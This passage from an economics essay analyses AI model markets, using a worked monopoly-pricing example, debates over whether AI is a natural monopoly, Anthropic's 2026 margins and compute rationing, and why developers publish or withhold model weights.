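Two prices solve this, about $32 and about $78. The lower one is better for customers, who buy about 68 million hours at that price.

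A developer without rivals will look for the price that brings in the most money above running costs. That price is $55, halfway between $10 and $100. At $55, the developer sells 45 million hours with a margin of $45 on each. This brings in $2,025 million above running costs and leaves a profit of $525 million after training costs.

The monopolist runs exactly half as many copies as it would if it priced at marginal cost, a result that depends on demand in this example being a straight line. If every 1% rise in price cut sales by 3%, the monopoly price would be just $15, and sales would be 70% lower than at the marginal cost of $10.

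### Why a bigger training bill does not raise the price

If training had cost $2,000 million and produced the same model, the monopoly price would still be $55, because training is a sunk cost: no price the developer chooses now can change what it has already spent. Raising the price to $60 to help cover the larger bill would reduce its earnings above running costs from $2,025 million to $2,000 million. The larger bill lowers the developer's profit from $525 million to $25 million without affecting customers.

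The training cost does matter before training starts. At a single price, the developer can earn at most $2,025 million above running costs, so it won't train the model if it expects training to cost more than that.

The need to recover training costs also gives the developer a reason to guard the weights. If several other companies had the file and enough chips, competition between them would push the price towards $10, and the developer would lose what it spent on training. Some developers publish their weights anyway. In this example, cost recovery determines whether a model gets built and how closely its owner guards it, but the number of copies that run depends on market power and the supply of chips.

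This result depends on the developer being able to choose the most profitable price. If a regulator or a likely new competitor held the price to the break-even level, customers would pay for the larger bill. The lowest break-even price would rise from $32 to $50, and sales would fall from 68 million hours to 50 million. The result also assumes that the extra spending doesn't improve the model in any way customers would notice. More training usually produces a model that is better or cheaper to run, which changes the most profitable price by changing demand or the marginal cost.

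Some models worth building would not get built. At a price of $10, customers would get hours worth $4,050 million more than they paid. A model that cost $3,000 million to train would therefore be worth more to society than it cost, but its owner could not recover the training cost at any single price.

### Scarce chips and rival sellers

Now suppose the developer has chips for only 30 million hours. It can raise the price to $70 an hour and still sell all of them, which leaves a profit of $300 million after training costs. Another million hours would add about $29 million to its profit, so it would pay well above the normal running cost to get more chips. It would keep adding copies until it reached 45 million hours. After that, it would do better to use spare chips for research, rent them out or leave them idle.

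A high price therefore doesn't prove market power, because ten competing developers with enough chips for 30 million hours in total would also sell at $70.

The company that owns the chips may also have market power. Suppose it has no competitors and charges the developer a single hourly rate. Its most profitable rate is $55 per copy-hour. The developer then adds its own margin and sells only 22.5 million hours at $77.50 each. This would earn the developer about $506 million before training costs, too little to cover training, so it would not train the model and the chip owner would lose its customer. Both would do better with a lower hourly rate combined with some other form of payment. This may be one reason cloud companies took equity stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

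Next, suppose two developers have each spent $1,500 million on equally good models. Each decides how many hours to offer, given what the other is offering. If one sells 30 million hours, the other earns the most by selling 30 million too, so the total is 60 million hours at $40. Customers get a third more hours than from the monopolist. But each developer earns only $900 million above running costs and is $600 million short, so neither would have trained its model if it had expected the other to train one too. If they undercut each other's prices instead, the price would fall to $10 and each would lose all $1,500 million.

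If the market were twice as large, each developer would earn $1,800 million and both would recover their costs. The number of developers that can survive therefore depends on how large the training cost is relative to the market.

### Charging customers different prices

A single seller can run more copies and earn more if it can charge customers different prices. In the example, it would do best to sell 30 million hours at $70 to the customers who value the model most, and another 30 million at $40 to the next group. It would earn $2,700 million above running costs, so it could afford to train a more expensive model. But it has to stop the first group from buying at $40, perhaps by making the cheaper service slower or limiting how much each customer can use.

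| Situation | Price per hour | Copy-hours (millions) | Profit after training ($ millions) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equal to marginal cost | $10 | 90 | −1,500 | Someone else pays for training |
| Lowest break-even price | $32 | 68 | 0 | A price cap or a credible threat of entry |
| One seller, one price | $55 | 45 | 525 | No close substitute |
| One seller, limited chips | $70 | 30 | 300 | No way to get more chips in time |
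| Two equal rivals | $40 | 60 | −600 each | Identical models; each chooses a quantity |
| One seller, two prices | $70 and $40 | 60 | 1,200 | Customers can't switch to the lower price |

In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin work out the most profitable menu of token packages for a monopolist that cannot tell how much each customer values its model. Only the customers who value the model most get the efficient number of tokens. The others get fewer, because a generous cheap package would tempt customers away from the expensive ones. If customers' valuations are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, their formula implies that the half who value the model least buy nothing.

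Under some conditions, the seller can get the same result by charging a fee for a budget that the customer spends on tokens at marginal cost. This resembles a subscription with a usage limit. Until the budget runs out, the customer pays only the seller's own cost for each additional copy.

Cheaper competitors can still serve customers that a monopolist would exclude. Bergemann and colleagues add a group of rivals that sell a weaker model at marginal cost, as companies hosting open-weight models might. Customers with low valuations then use only the rivals' model. Those with intermediate valuations buy just enough from the leader that they have no reason to buy more from the rivals, and those with high valuations buy what they would have bought from a monopolist. This result assumes that the rivals' model gains nothing from fine-tuning. Depending on the costs, any of the three groups may be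 empty.

Access fees are another way to charge customers different amounts. If all the customers in the worked example were identical, the developer could charge $10 an hour plus access fees totalling $4,050 million. It would sell all 90 million hours and keep the whole benefit. The textbook advice to such a seller is to set a low usage fee and take its profit from the access fee, because a fixed fee does not discourage use.

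That advice assumes a fixed number of customers. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, let firms enter and leave the market. They study a country that imports AI from a monopolist, which charges each firm an access fee and a fee per unit of use. If national income stayed the same, an access fee equal to a firm's other fixed costs would halve the number of firms. Each fee also limits the other, because a firm that pays more for access will adopt AI only if usage is cheaper. If a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other, so Athey and Scott Morton conclude that effective regulation has to cover both.

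Athey and Scott Morton assume that the monopolist's profits leave the country and that AI replaces all unskilled workers in the industry that adopts it. They also count the monopolist's fees as profit without subtracting the cost of training or running the model. This makes capping the fees look more attractive than it would if a developer still had to pay for the next model. They acknowledge that restricting profits too aggressively might weaken the incentive to innovate.

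### Increasing returns from training once

In the worked example, a developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. In practice it can also use some of the chips to train a better model, so its output may more than double. Epoch AI puts this in a formula:

output ∝ I × T^c

I is the compute for running copies (inference), T is the compute for training, and c measures how well training substitutes for inference. If c is 1, ten times more training compute lets the developer get the same output with a tenth of the inference compute, and doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Villalobos and Atkinson found that 16 times more training compute could cut inference compute to a fifth. That implies a c of about 0.6, in which case doubling both kinds of compute would roughly triple output.

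The same formula gives how much output is lost when chips are divided between competitors. If two developers each had half the compute and trained their own model, together they would produce half as much as a single developer with all of it if c is 1, and about two-thirds as much if c is 0.6.

This argument for having one large developer has limits. According to Epoch AI, the trade-off between training and inference usually holds only over a few orders of magnitude. For any task, more training probably stops helping beyond some point. Once both developers have passed that point, the second still duplicates the cost of training, but its copies are no less productive.

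The formula also describes what a developer can produce at constant prices, not what it will choose to sell. If the monopolist in the worked example had chips for 90 million hours instead of 45 million, it would still sell 45 million. If better training halved its running cost to $5, it would sell only 2.5 million more. A single owner could use the world's chips more productively than several competitors and still supply fewer copies.

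### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. The worked example meets this definition, because two developers would spend $3,000 million on training, while one would spend $1,500 million. Legal scholars have argued that the AI industry also meets the definition. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, cite the concentration among chip suppliers and cloud companies. They and others also expect a popular model to collect more user data, which would improve it and attract still more users. Their proposals include regulating AI companies' prices, as governments do for utilities. In the worked example, a regulator would aim for the break-even price of $32.

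Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also see strong reasons for concern about competition. The rewards from advanced AI could be so large that it makes sense for companies to race to become the dominant supplier. If so, two rivals may each accept a $600 million loss on this year's models for a chance at a monopoly later, and losses alone won't show that either will soon leave the market. *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, raises the same concern as Federal Trade Commission staff about close ties between technology giants and AI labs.

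Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, but argue that the training cost has to be compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of running ChatGPT at about $5 billion a year, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On those figures, the market could support several developers.

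A single training run is too small a measure of the fixed cost, though. Research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and half of its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill is about $8 billion. If running models cost a similar amount, only about $5 billion of revenue would be left to pay for research and training. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses to investment in research and growth, but research spending is not optional for a developer that would lose its customers without it. The comparison between revenue and compute spending has since become more favourable to their argument. Anthropic had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026), and spent nearly $10 billion on compute of all kinds.

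Goldstein and Salib also argue that the leader's advantage never lasts long. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with training compute, so a developer can get close to the best model for a small fraction of the price. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while DeepSeek trained its better V3 model in late 2024 for just over $5 million, though they acknowledge that this figure leaves out earlier research. They write that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, a competitor could soon have built a second line cheaply.

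But if followers catch up too quickly, the leader cannot recover its costs. Suppose the monopolist in the worked example earns its $2,025 million evenly over a year. It needs almost nine months to recover its $1,500 million cost. If an equally good free model arrives after six months, which is about the lag Goldstein and Salib describe, the monopolist has earned only about $1,013 million. If it had foreseen this, it wouldn't have trained the model. In a market one and a half times as large, six months would be just long enough to recover the cost.

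Goldstein and Salib regard a short period of high profits as useful. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which suggests that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still make a profit. On this view, utility-style price regulation would be a mistake, because nobody can predict well enough which improvements to AI are worth paying for. Nobody has shown that the current lag is about the right length, but developers keep paying for larger training runs, which suggests that they expect it to be long enough.

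The essay gives less weight to user data. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This depends more on good problems than on a large number of users. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could become important again if models have to learn physical trades by guiding people through the work.

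Customers don't see AI models as interchangeable. Some prefer one model for writing code and another for mathematics, and may pay for both. Developers with different products can therefore each charge more than identical rivals could, so the two-rival case in the worked example is too pessimistic.

Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible 2045 economy in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion of revenue and a profit margin of about 1%, with prices just above the cost of running the models. If that 1% is the margin over running costs alone, each company has about $100 billion a year to spend on training and research. The four could survive on such thin margins only if keeping up with rivals costs each of them less than $100 billion a year.

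### The Coase conjecture and rented copies

Even a monopolist may have to compete with its own future price cuts if it sells something durable. Ronald Coase argued this in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), using the example of someone who owns all the land in a country.

Suppose the developer in the worked example sold permanent licences to run copies, with prices converted to dollars per hour of use. It would first sell to the customers willing to pay $55, then cut the price to $32.50 to reach customers who value the model less, then to $21.25, and so on. Customers who expect these cuts will not pay $55. According to the Coase conjecture, if customers are patient and the developer can cut prices quickly and cannot credibly promise not to, the price will be close to $10 from the start and the developer will sell close to 90 million hours. The developer would then have almost no market power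 and would not recover its training cost.

Most developers of leading models avoid the problem by renting out copies, a solution Coase suggested. A customer who rents a copy on Monday has to pay again on Tuesday, so if the developer cuts Tuesday's price to reach new customers, it also earns less from everyone who would have paid $55. The developer has no reason to cut the price, so customers gain nothing by waiting. The conjecture therefore gives little reason to expect a monopolist that rents out its model to run more than 45 million hours.

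The conjecture may still apply to some rented work. Because a translation lasts, a company that wants its archive translated needs to rent a copy for the job only once, and it can wait a year if it expects lower prices. The conjecture would also become relevant if the developer sold the weights themselves, or if customers could use the model's answers to train a lasting substitute.

Falling prices alone are not evidence for the conjecture. Goldstein and Salib cite an eightfold drop in OpenAI's input price, from $10 per million tokens for its o3 model to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Competition or cheaper inference could explain such a drop without any customers holding out for a better price.

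### Whether a bust would leave fewer owners

Some analysts expect spending on AI infrastructure to end in a bust, after which the strongest companies would buy up the rest. The research firm Gartner estimates that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their announced spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. According to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), Gartner expects them to earn no more than $3.6 trillion. Gartner also predicts that over 80% of neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, will lose their independence by 2030. Hyperscalers could keep investing for years using their other income.

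The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that large technology companies can absorb losses while they look for profitable uses of AI, and that they earn money from demand for cloud services. John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, told CNBC that nearly every AI market Gartner tracks will probably shrink to two companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*. The report names Anthropic and OpenAI as the two for frontier models.

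American railways consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track (Kshirsagar 2025, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*). Electricity and telecoms companies also consolidated after their own crashes. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a railway-style bust in AI could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

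Customers still benefited from those earlier busts. Railway track and fibre-optic cable lasted for decades, and the owners charged by weight or bandwidth rather than taking a share of what customers earned. Kshirsagar doubts that AI will follow this pattern, because chips become obsolete much faster and cloud companies can compete with the businesses they supply.

In the worked example, if one of the two sellers leaves the market, sales fall from 60 million hours to 45 million and the price rises from $40 to $55. A bust would also make chips cheaper, but that would not make up for the lost competitor. Even if running a copy cost nothing, the remaining seller would charge $50 and sell 50 million hours. This comparison assumes that demand holds up and no new developer enters, but a bust could well begin with a fall in demand.

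Gartner's forecast for neoclouds is mostly about who owns chips, not how many developers sell models. If the developers survived, customers could have as much choice as before, but the developers would have fewer chip owners to bargain with when renting computing capacity.

Governments could also use a bust to add a public owner of data centres. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes building a public cloud from stranded data centres. A public cloud would need models as well as chips. Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models could be the assets from this boom that remain useful after a crash, and model weights, unlike chips, don't wear out.

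## Prices, margins and usage limits in the market

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, but it still made an operating loss, largely because of research and training costs. It also limited many customers' usage and said it had too few chips to meet demand. Prices and company accounts offer some evidence on whether developers are short of chips or are running fewer copies than they could to keep prices up.

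### What an hour of a copy sells for

Developers mostly charge by the token. Customers who pay by use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. The table converts Anthropic's token prices into hourly prices for a copy that writes 45 tokens a second, or 162,000 an hour, which is the top speed of the full 16-chip machine described earlier.

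| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One hour of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $1.62 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $3.24 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $8.10 |

Input is charged separately and can cost more than output when a model keeps rereading long files. At the same speed, an hour of output from Mistral Large 4 sells for 34 cents. Anthropic's models may be larger and cost more to run, so the price gap may not be all profit.

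### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

For *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected the prices of 318 models on 28 March 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. Du added 62 dated prices going back to 2020 and training costs from Epoch AI. The main finding is that the price per million input tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025.

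Comparing prices at a roughly constant level of ability is more useful. GPT-4 cost $30 in March 2023. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Du reports beats GPT-4 on most benchmarks, cost a three-hundredth as much 23 months later. Benchmarks can overstate a newer model's ability if its developer trained it with them in mind, but probably not by enough to offset a 300-fold fall in price.

The price of the most capable models has fallen much less. Fable 5.1 costs a third of what GPT-4 did three and a half years earlier. Du finds that prices halve every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, with almost no trend among flagships. But Du defines flagships as models that cost more than $5, so a model whose price drops below $5 leaves the tier, and its price cut isn't counted in the flagship trend. Du also classes GPT-4 as a flagship but uses it as the starting point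 for the middle tier's decline. Comparing Fable 5.1 with GPT-4 is cruder, but it doesn't depend on how the tiers are defined.

A lower token price does not guarantee a cheaper task. As PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains, an agent works in a loop and rereads a growing history at each step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. Over 40 steps, the agent reads 1.64 million tokens, which cost $6.56 at $4 per million. A harder task might take 80 steps and 6.48 million tokens, which would cost $12.96 even if the price had halved to $2 per million. Failed attempts add to the bill, while discounts for reused input reduce it.

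This argument about how agents work doesn't measure how the cost of hard tasks has changed. The cost of a given task does seem to fall. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These are Anthropic's claims about its own products. Customers have responded by buying far more. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

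### Do customers pay for training?

Du also looked for a link between training cost and price, using the 18 models for which both were available:

ln(price) = constant + 0.432 × ln(training cost)

By this estimate, a model that cost twice as much to train sells for about 35% more. Du concludes that developers pass on part of the training cost and spread the rest over more users.

The data are too limited for that. The standard error is 0.204, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.86. When Du allows for differences between vendors, the estimate falls to 0.129, or about 9% more for a doubling. But this estimate uses 12 models from nine vendors and also controls for model size, which leaves almost no data for estimating the link.

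A precise estimate would not settle the matter either, because more expensive training usually produces a better model, and often one that costs more to run. Prices would then rise with training costs even if developers ignored what they had already spent on training, as the monopolist in the worked example did.

Du bases the case for market power partly on DeepSeek-R1, which launched in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for its reasoning model o1. Du argues that if reasoning were inherently expensive to provide, nobody could profitably sell it for $0.55. The argument depends on DeepSeek making a profit and on o1 costing about as much to run as R1.

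The first assumption is at least plausible. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 96 chips can run R1 for $0.26 per million output tokens. DeepSeek charged twice that per million input tokens, which are normally cheaper to process. The estimate assumes the cluster runs continuously and covers only the cost of generating output.

A small operator could not have matched that price. The same analysis estimates a cost of about $21 per million tokens on a much smaller system that serves about 16 users at 17 tokens a second. The 96-chip cluster produces enough tokens for more than 15,000 users at that speed. A company that wants to host an open-weight model cheaply therefore needs a large cluster and enough customers to fill it.

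### More sellers on the same owners' chips

Du estimates that the Herfindahl index for sales of model use fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. This is equivalent to going from about two sellers of equal size to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek reached 13% within 18 months of entering the market.

Du had no data on transaction volumes and estimated market shares from proxies, so the evidence that the index fell is stronger than the estimate of how far. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" and sees less need for antitrust action, but that label depends on an old threshold of 2,500. Under the current American threshold of 1,800, a market scoring 2,086 is still highly concentrated.

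Over part of the same period, the five hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose from 63% to 71%. The two trends are compatible because a developer can enter the market without owning chips. If five equal developers all rented from one company, the index would be 2,000 for sales and 10,000 for chip ownership. The real market is less concentrated than that, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. As a result, a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic may still be paying Microsoft indirectly.

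Having more sellers to choose from gives customers some protection against one developer's prices or refusal to serve them, but much less against a chip owner that supplies several of those sellers.

### Margins before and after research

The best figures on margins come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its planned stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware used the filing to break down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The last two rows are Tom's Hardware's estimates.

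| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | up to $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | 66% |

Revenue was $16.29 billion, and 85% of it was left after the cost of serving customers, up from 12% a year earlier. After also subtracting sales and marketing costs, which include the fees cloud companies take for reselling Claude, 66% was left.

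The 85% margin depends partly on accounting choices. When a cloud company sells Claude, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and running the model costs $15. The margin is 85% by Anthropic's method, but 81% if only the $80 that reaches Anthropic counts as revenue. The margin also depends on how Anthropic's accountants divide the compute bill between customers and research, since both use the same pool of compute.

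The 85% and 66% figures both exclude research and training costs. With those included, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, along with $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, its third-quarter operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

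Customers therefore now pay for the cost of serving them and nearly all of Anthropic's current research, but they have not yet paid for its earlier research. Anthropic's operating losses were $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Including the first nine months of 2026, the total is about $12.3 billion.

OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts were leaked, and the Financial Times verified the leak. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. The costs include research and training, so OpenAI's margin on inference can't be calculated from these totals.

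In 2025, the easiest year for comparing the two companies, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue and Anthropic spent about $2.76. Anthropic's annual figures for 2025 are probably audited, because American rules require this for a prospectus, but its 2026 figures are not.

### How operators ration use

A developer that charges a flat monthly fee needs to limit use even when chips are plentiful, because each extra message adds to its costs but not its revenue. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans, which have higher allowances, cost $100 or $200. A limit that resets every few hours spreads use over the day, while a weekly limit restrains people who run agents around the clock. Limits also get heavy users to identify themselves by paying for a bigger plan, much as in the menus that Bergemann and colleagues analysed.

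Limits at busy hours are a better sign of a shortage. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that before May 2026, Anthropic used five-hour limits and peak-hour caps to avoid overloading its servers. Even so, its main services were available only about 99.1% of the time, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year. When it leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May, it raised the limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, and for businesses that build on its models.

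Operators can also charge according to how soon customers need results. Anthropic discounts batch jobs, which wait until it has spare capacity. Faster service normally costs more because one fast copy takes up chip time that could have run several slow ones.

### A shortage or a choice?

A high margin isn't enough to tell whether a seller is short of chips or deliberately restricting supply. In the worked example, the monopolist with plenty of chips charged $55 for an hour that cost $10, a margin of 82%, while the one short of chips charged $70, a margin of 86%. Anthropic's margin of 85% would be consistent with either explanation.

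A developer that holds copies back to keep its price up already has more chips than it wants to use for customers, so it wouldn't pay extra to get more for them. Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, which it said in a filing cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts. The filing also said it expected to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. That points to a shortage of chips rather than an effort to keep prices up, although Anthropic may have wanted some of those chips for research.

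If chips limit sales, more chips should also lead to more sales. Anthropic raised its usage limits as soon as it announced the Colossus lease, and its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters despite the price cuts. The revenue growth alone proves little because demand was also growing, so the timing of the higher usage limits is better evidence that chips were limiting sales.

A textbook monopolist restricts sales by setting a high price, then sells to everyone who will pay it, so turning away paying customers is another sign that a company isn't pricing like one. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company about to sell shares has a reason to say that customers want more than it can supply, but it can also face legal liability for misleading investors. If the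 statement is true, Anthropic was charging less than the price at which demand would have matched its supply, perhaps to keep customers from moving to a competitor.

The evidence therefore favours a shortage, at least at Anthropic. But that is only one company, and nobody outside it can see how many of its chips are idle or how usage changes from hour to hour. A developer could also be short of chips this year and restrict sales later. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and a large part of that capacity has yet to arrive. If usage limits stayed tight after it arrived, a shortage would be a much less convincing explanation.

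Anthropic's own decisions also contribute to the shortage. If it had moved a tenth of its training, research and internal compute to paying customers in the first half of 2026, it could have served them with about 25% more compute. It does not disclose how it decides the split. Reserving chips for research is different from restricting sales to raise prices, but both leave customers who reach a usage limit with fewer copies.

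### What an internal copy costs

Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google minimum amounts whether or not it uses their chips. Its commitments for the twelve months from October 2026 come to $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Once it has committed to pay for a chip, using it for another hour costs very little extra cash.

An hour of chip time still has an opportunity cost, which is what the chip would have earned in its best other use. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute that Anthropic used for paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. If Anthropic was turning customers away, each dollar of compute it kept for research cost it close to that much in lost sales, before deducting cloud companies' fees. The true figure would be lower if the next customers in line would have paid less than the average. At quiet hours, when chips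 would otherwise be idle, running an internal copy costs almost nothing.

On these figures, moving that tenth of research and internal compute to customers would have brought in up to $4 billion in half a year. Anthropic presumably expected the research to be worth more, since a developer that stops improving its models is likely to lose its customers.

Individual research projects can be cheap by comparison. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. Anthropic gave up at most $10,500 of revenue, or about 53 cents per agent-hour, assuming customers would have paid Fable 5.1's output price for every token. Each agent used fewer than three tokens a second on average. So most of the chips used for research instead of for customers are probably running training and experiments, which can occupy thousands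 of chips for weeks.

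## Keeping, releasing and imitating model weights

Anthropic could earn $6.80 for each dollar of compute it used for customers because nobody else can sell Claude without its permission. A developer that makes its money by selling inference has a strong reason to keep its weights secret, since if other companies could host the model, competition would push the price of using a copy towards the cost of running it. Yet Meta, Mistral AI and several Chinese developers published the weights of large models in 2026.

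### Why some developers publish

A company can gain from a published model without selling access to it. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the model, and cloud companies rent out the machines. A company that earns its money elsewhere can weaken a rival by giving away a model similar to the one the rival sells. A little-known start-up can gain users, and a government may want other countries to adopt its national models. Companies often have several of these motives and seldom admit that they want to hurt a competitor.

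Meta earns most of its money from advertising and doesn't rent out chips. It pioneered large open-weight models with its Llama series, then turned to closed models (whose weights the developer doesn't release) after reorganising its AI work, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Meta introduced the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that an open-weight version of Muse Spark would follow. That version came out on 15 October with 816 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

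Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control superintelligence. He also wanted American developers to lead in open-weight models, and complained that they face more restrictions on training data than their foreign competitors, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). But the argument about concentrated power applied just as well in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Commercial reasons may have mattered more, since Meta had little inference revenue to lose and a free model could take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

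Meta still kept some control over who profits from Muse Spark. The model's licence requires any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to get a separate agreement with Meta before selling access, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's licences have no such threshold, so any cloud company can host its models and keep the revenue.

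Mistral AI's licensing has become more restrictive. The company released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone sell access to the model. It previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month and published them on 29 October. Anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service needs a commercial licence from the company.

Restrictions on hosting help a developer recover its costs even after it publishes the weights. A customer may run Mistral's Large 4 for its own staff, but small operators pay far more per token than large ones (about 80 times as much in the estimates for DeepSeek-R1). Most customers will therefore want a large host, and that host has to pay Mistral. The host's price can stay above its running costs, up to the point where customers would rather run the model themselves.

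DeepSeek gave up this protection, and its reasons are less clear. It may have too few chips to serve the whole world, because American export rules limit what Chinese developers can buy. Foreign hosts can reach customers that DeepSeek could not. Chinese developers have gained users abroad by publishing weights. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, acknowledged building a product on an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. In July, dozens of start-ups urged the Trump administration to think carefully before banning foreign models. Users like these make a ban politically harder, which helps the Chinese developers even if the users never pay them.

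Government policy can also make publishing model weights easier. The Straits Times cited two sources who said the Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. If an open-weight model reaches a given score in October and a closed model first reached it in June, the lag is four months. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, used cyber tasks and found a lag of four to seven months.

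Neither figure measures how far open models trail the best existing models, because developers may use a new model internally for months before they sell it. The cyber estimate covers a narrower set of abilities but is more useful to someone worried about when hackers will get them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, shows how small the gap can be. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Western open-weight models are further behind. Mistral says Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on one widely used index, but acknowledges that Chinese ones score higher.

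A lag of a few months gives a developer little time to recover its training costs. The monopolist in the worked example needed almost nine months to earn back the $1,500 million it spent on training. If a free equivalent had arrived after four months, it would have earned only $675 million by then, or about $1,180 million if the equivalent had arrived after seven. With a four-month lag, the market would have to be more than twice as large for the developer to break even.

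This calculation assumes that customers leave as soon as a free model catches up, but they have not. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter when K3 appeared. Some customers will pay for the best model available, and closed developers keep releasing new ones. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 by October. These developers have to release each new model before the last one has a free equivalent.

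Running a model with published weights still requires chips. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, holding the weights takes at least 35 H100s. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it was short of compute. It had promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Publication lets other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not, but only if they have spare chips, and five American companies own most of those.

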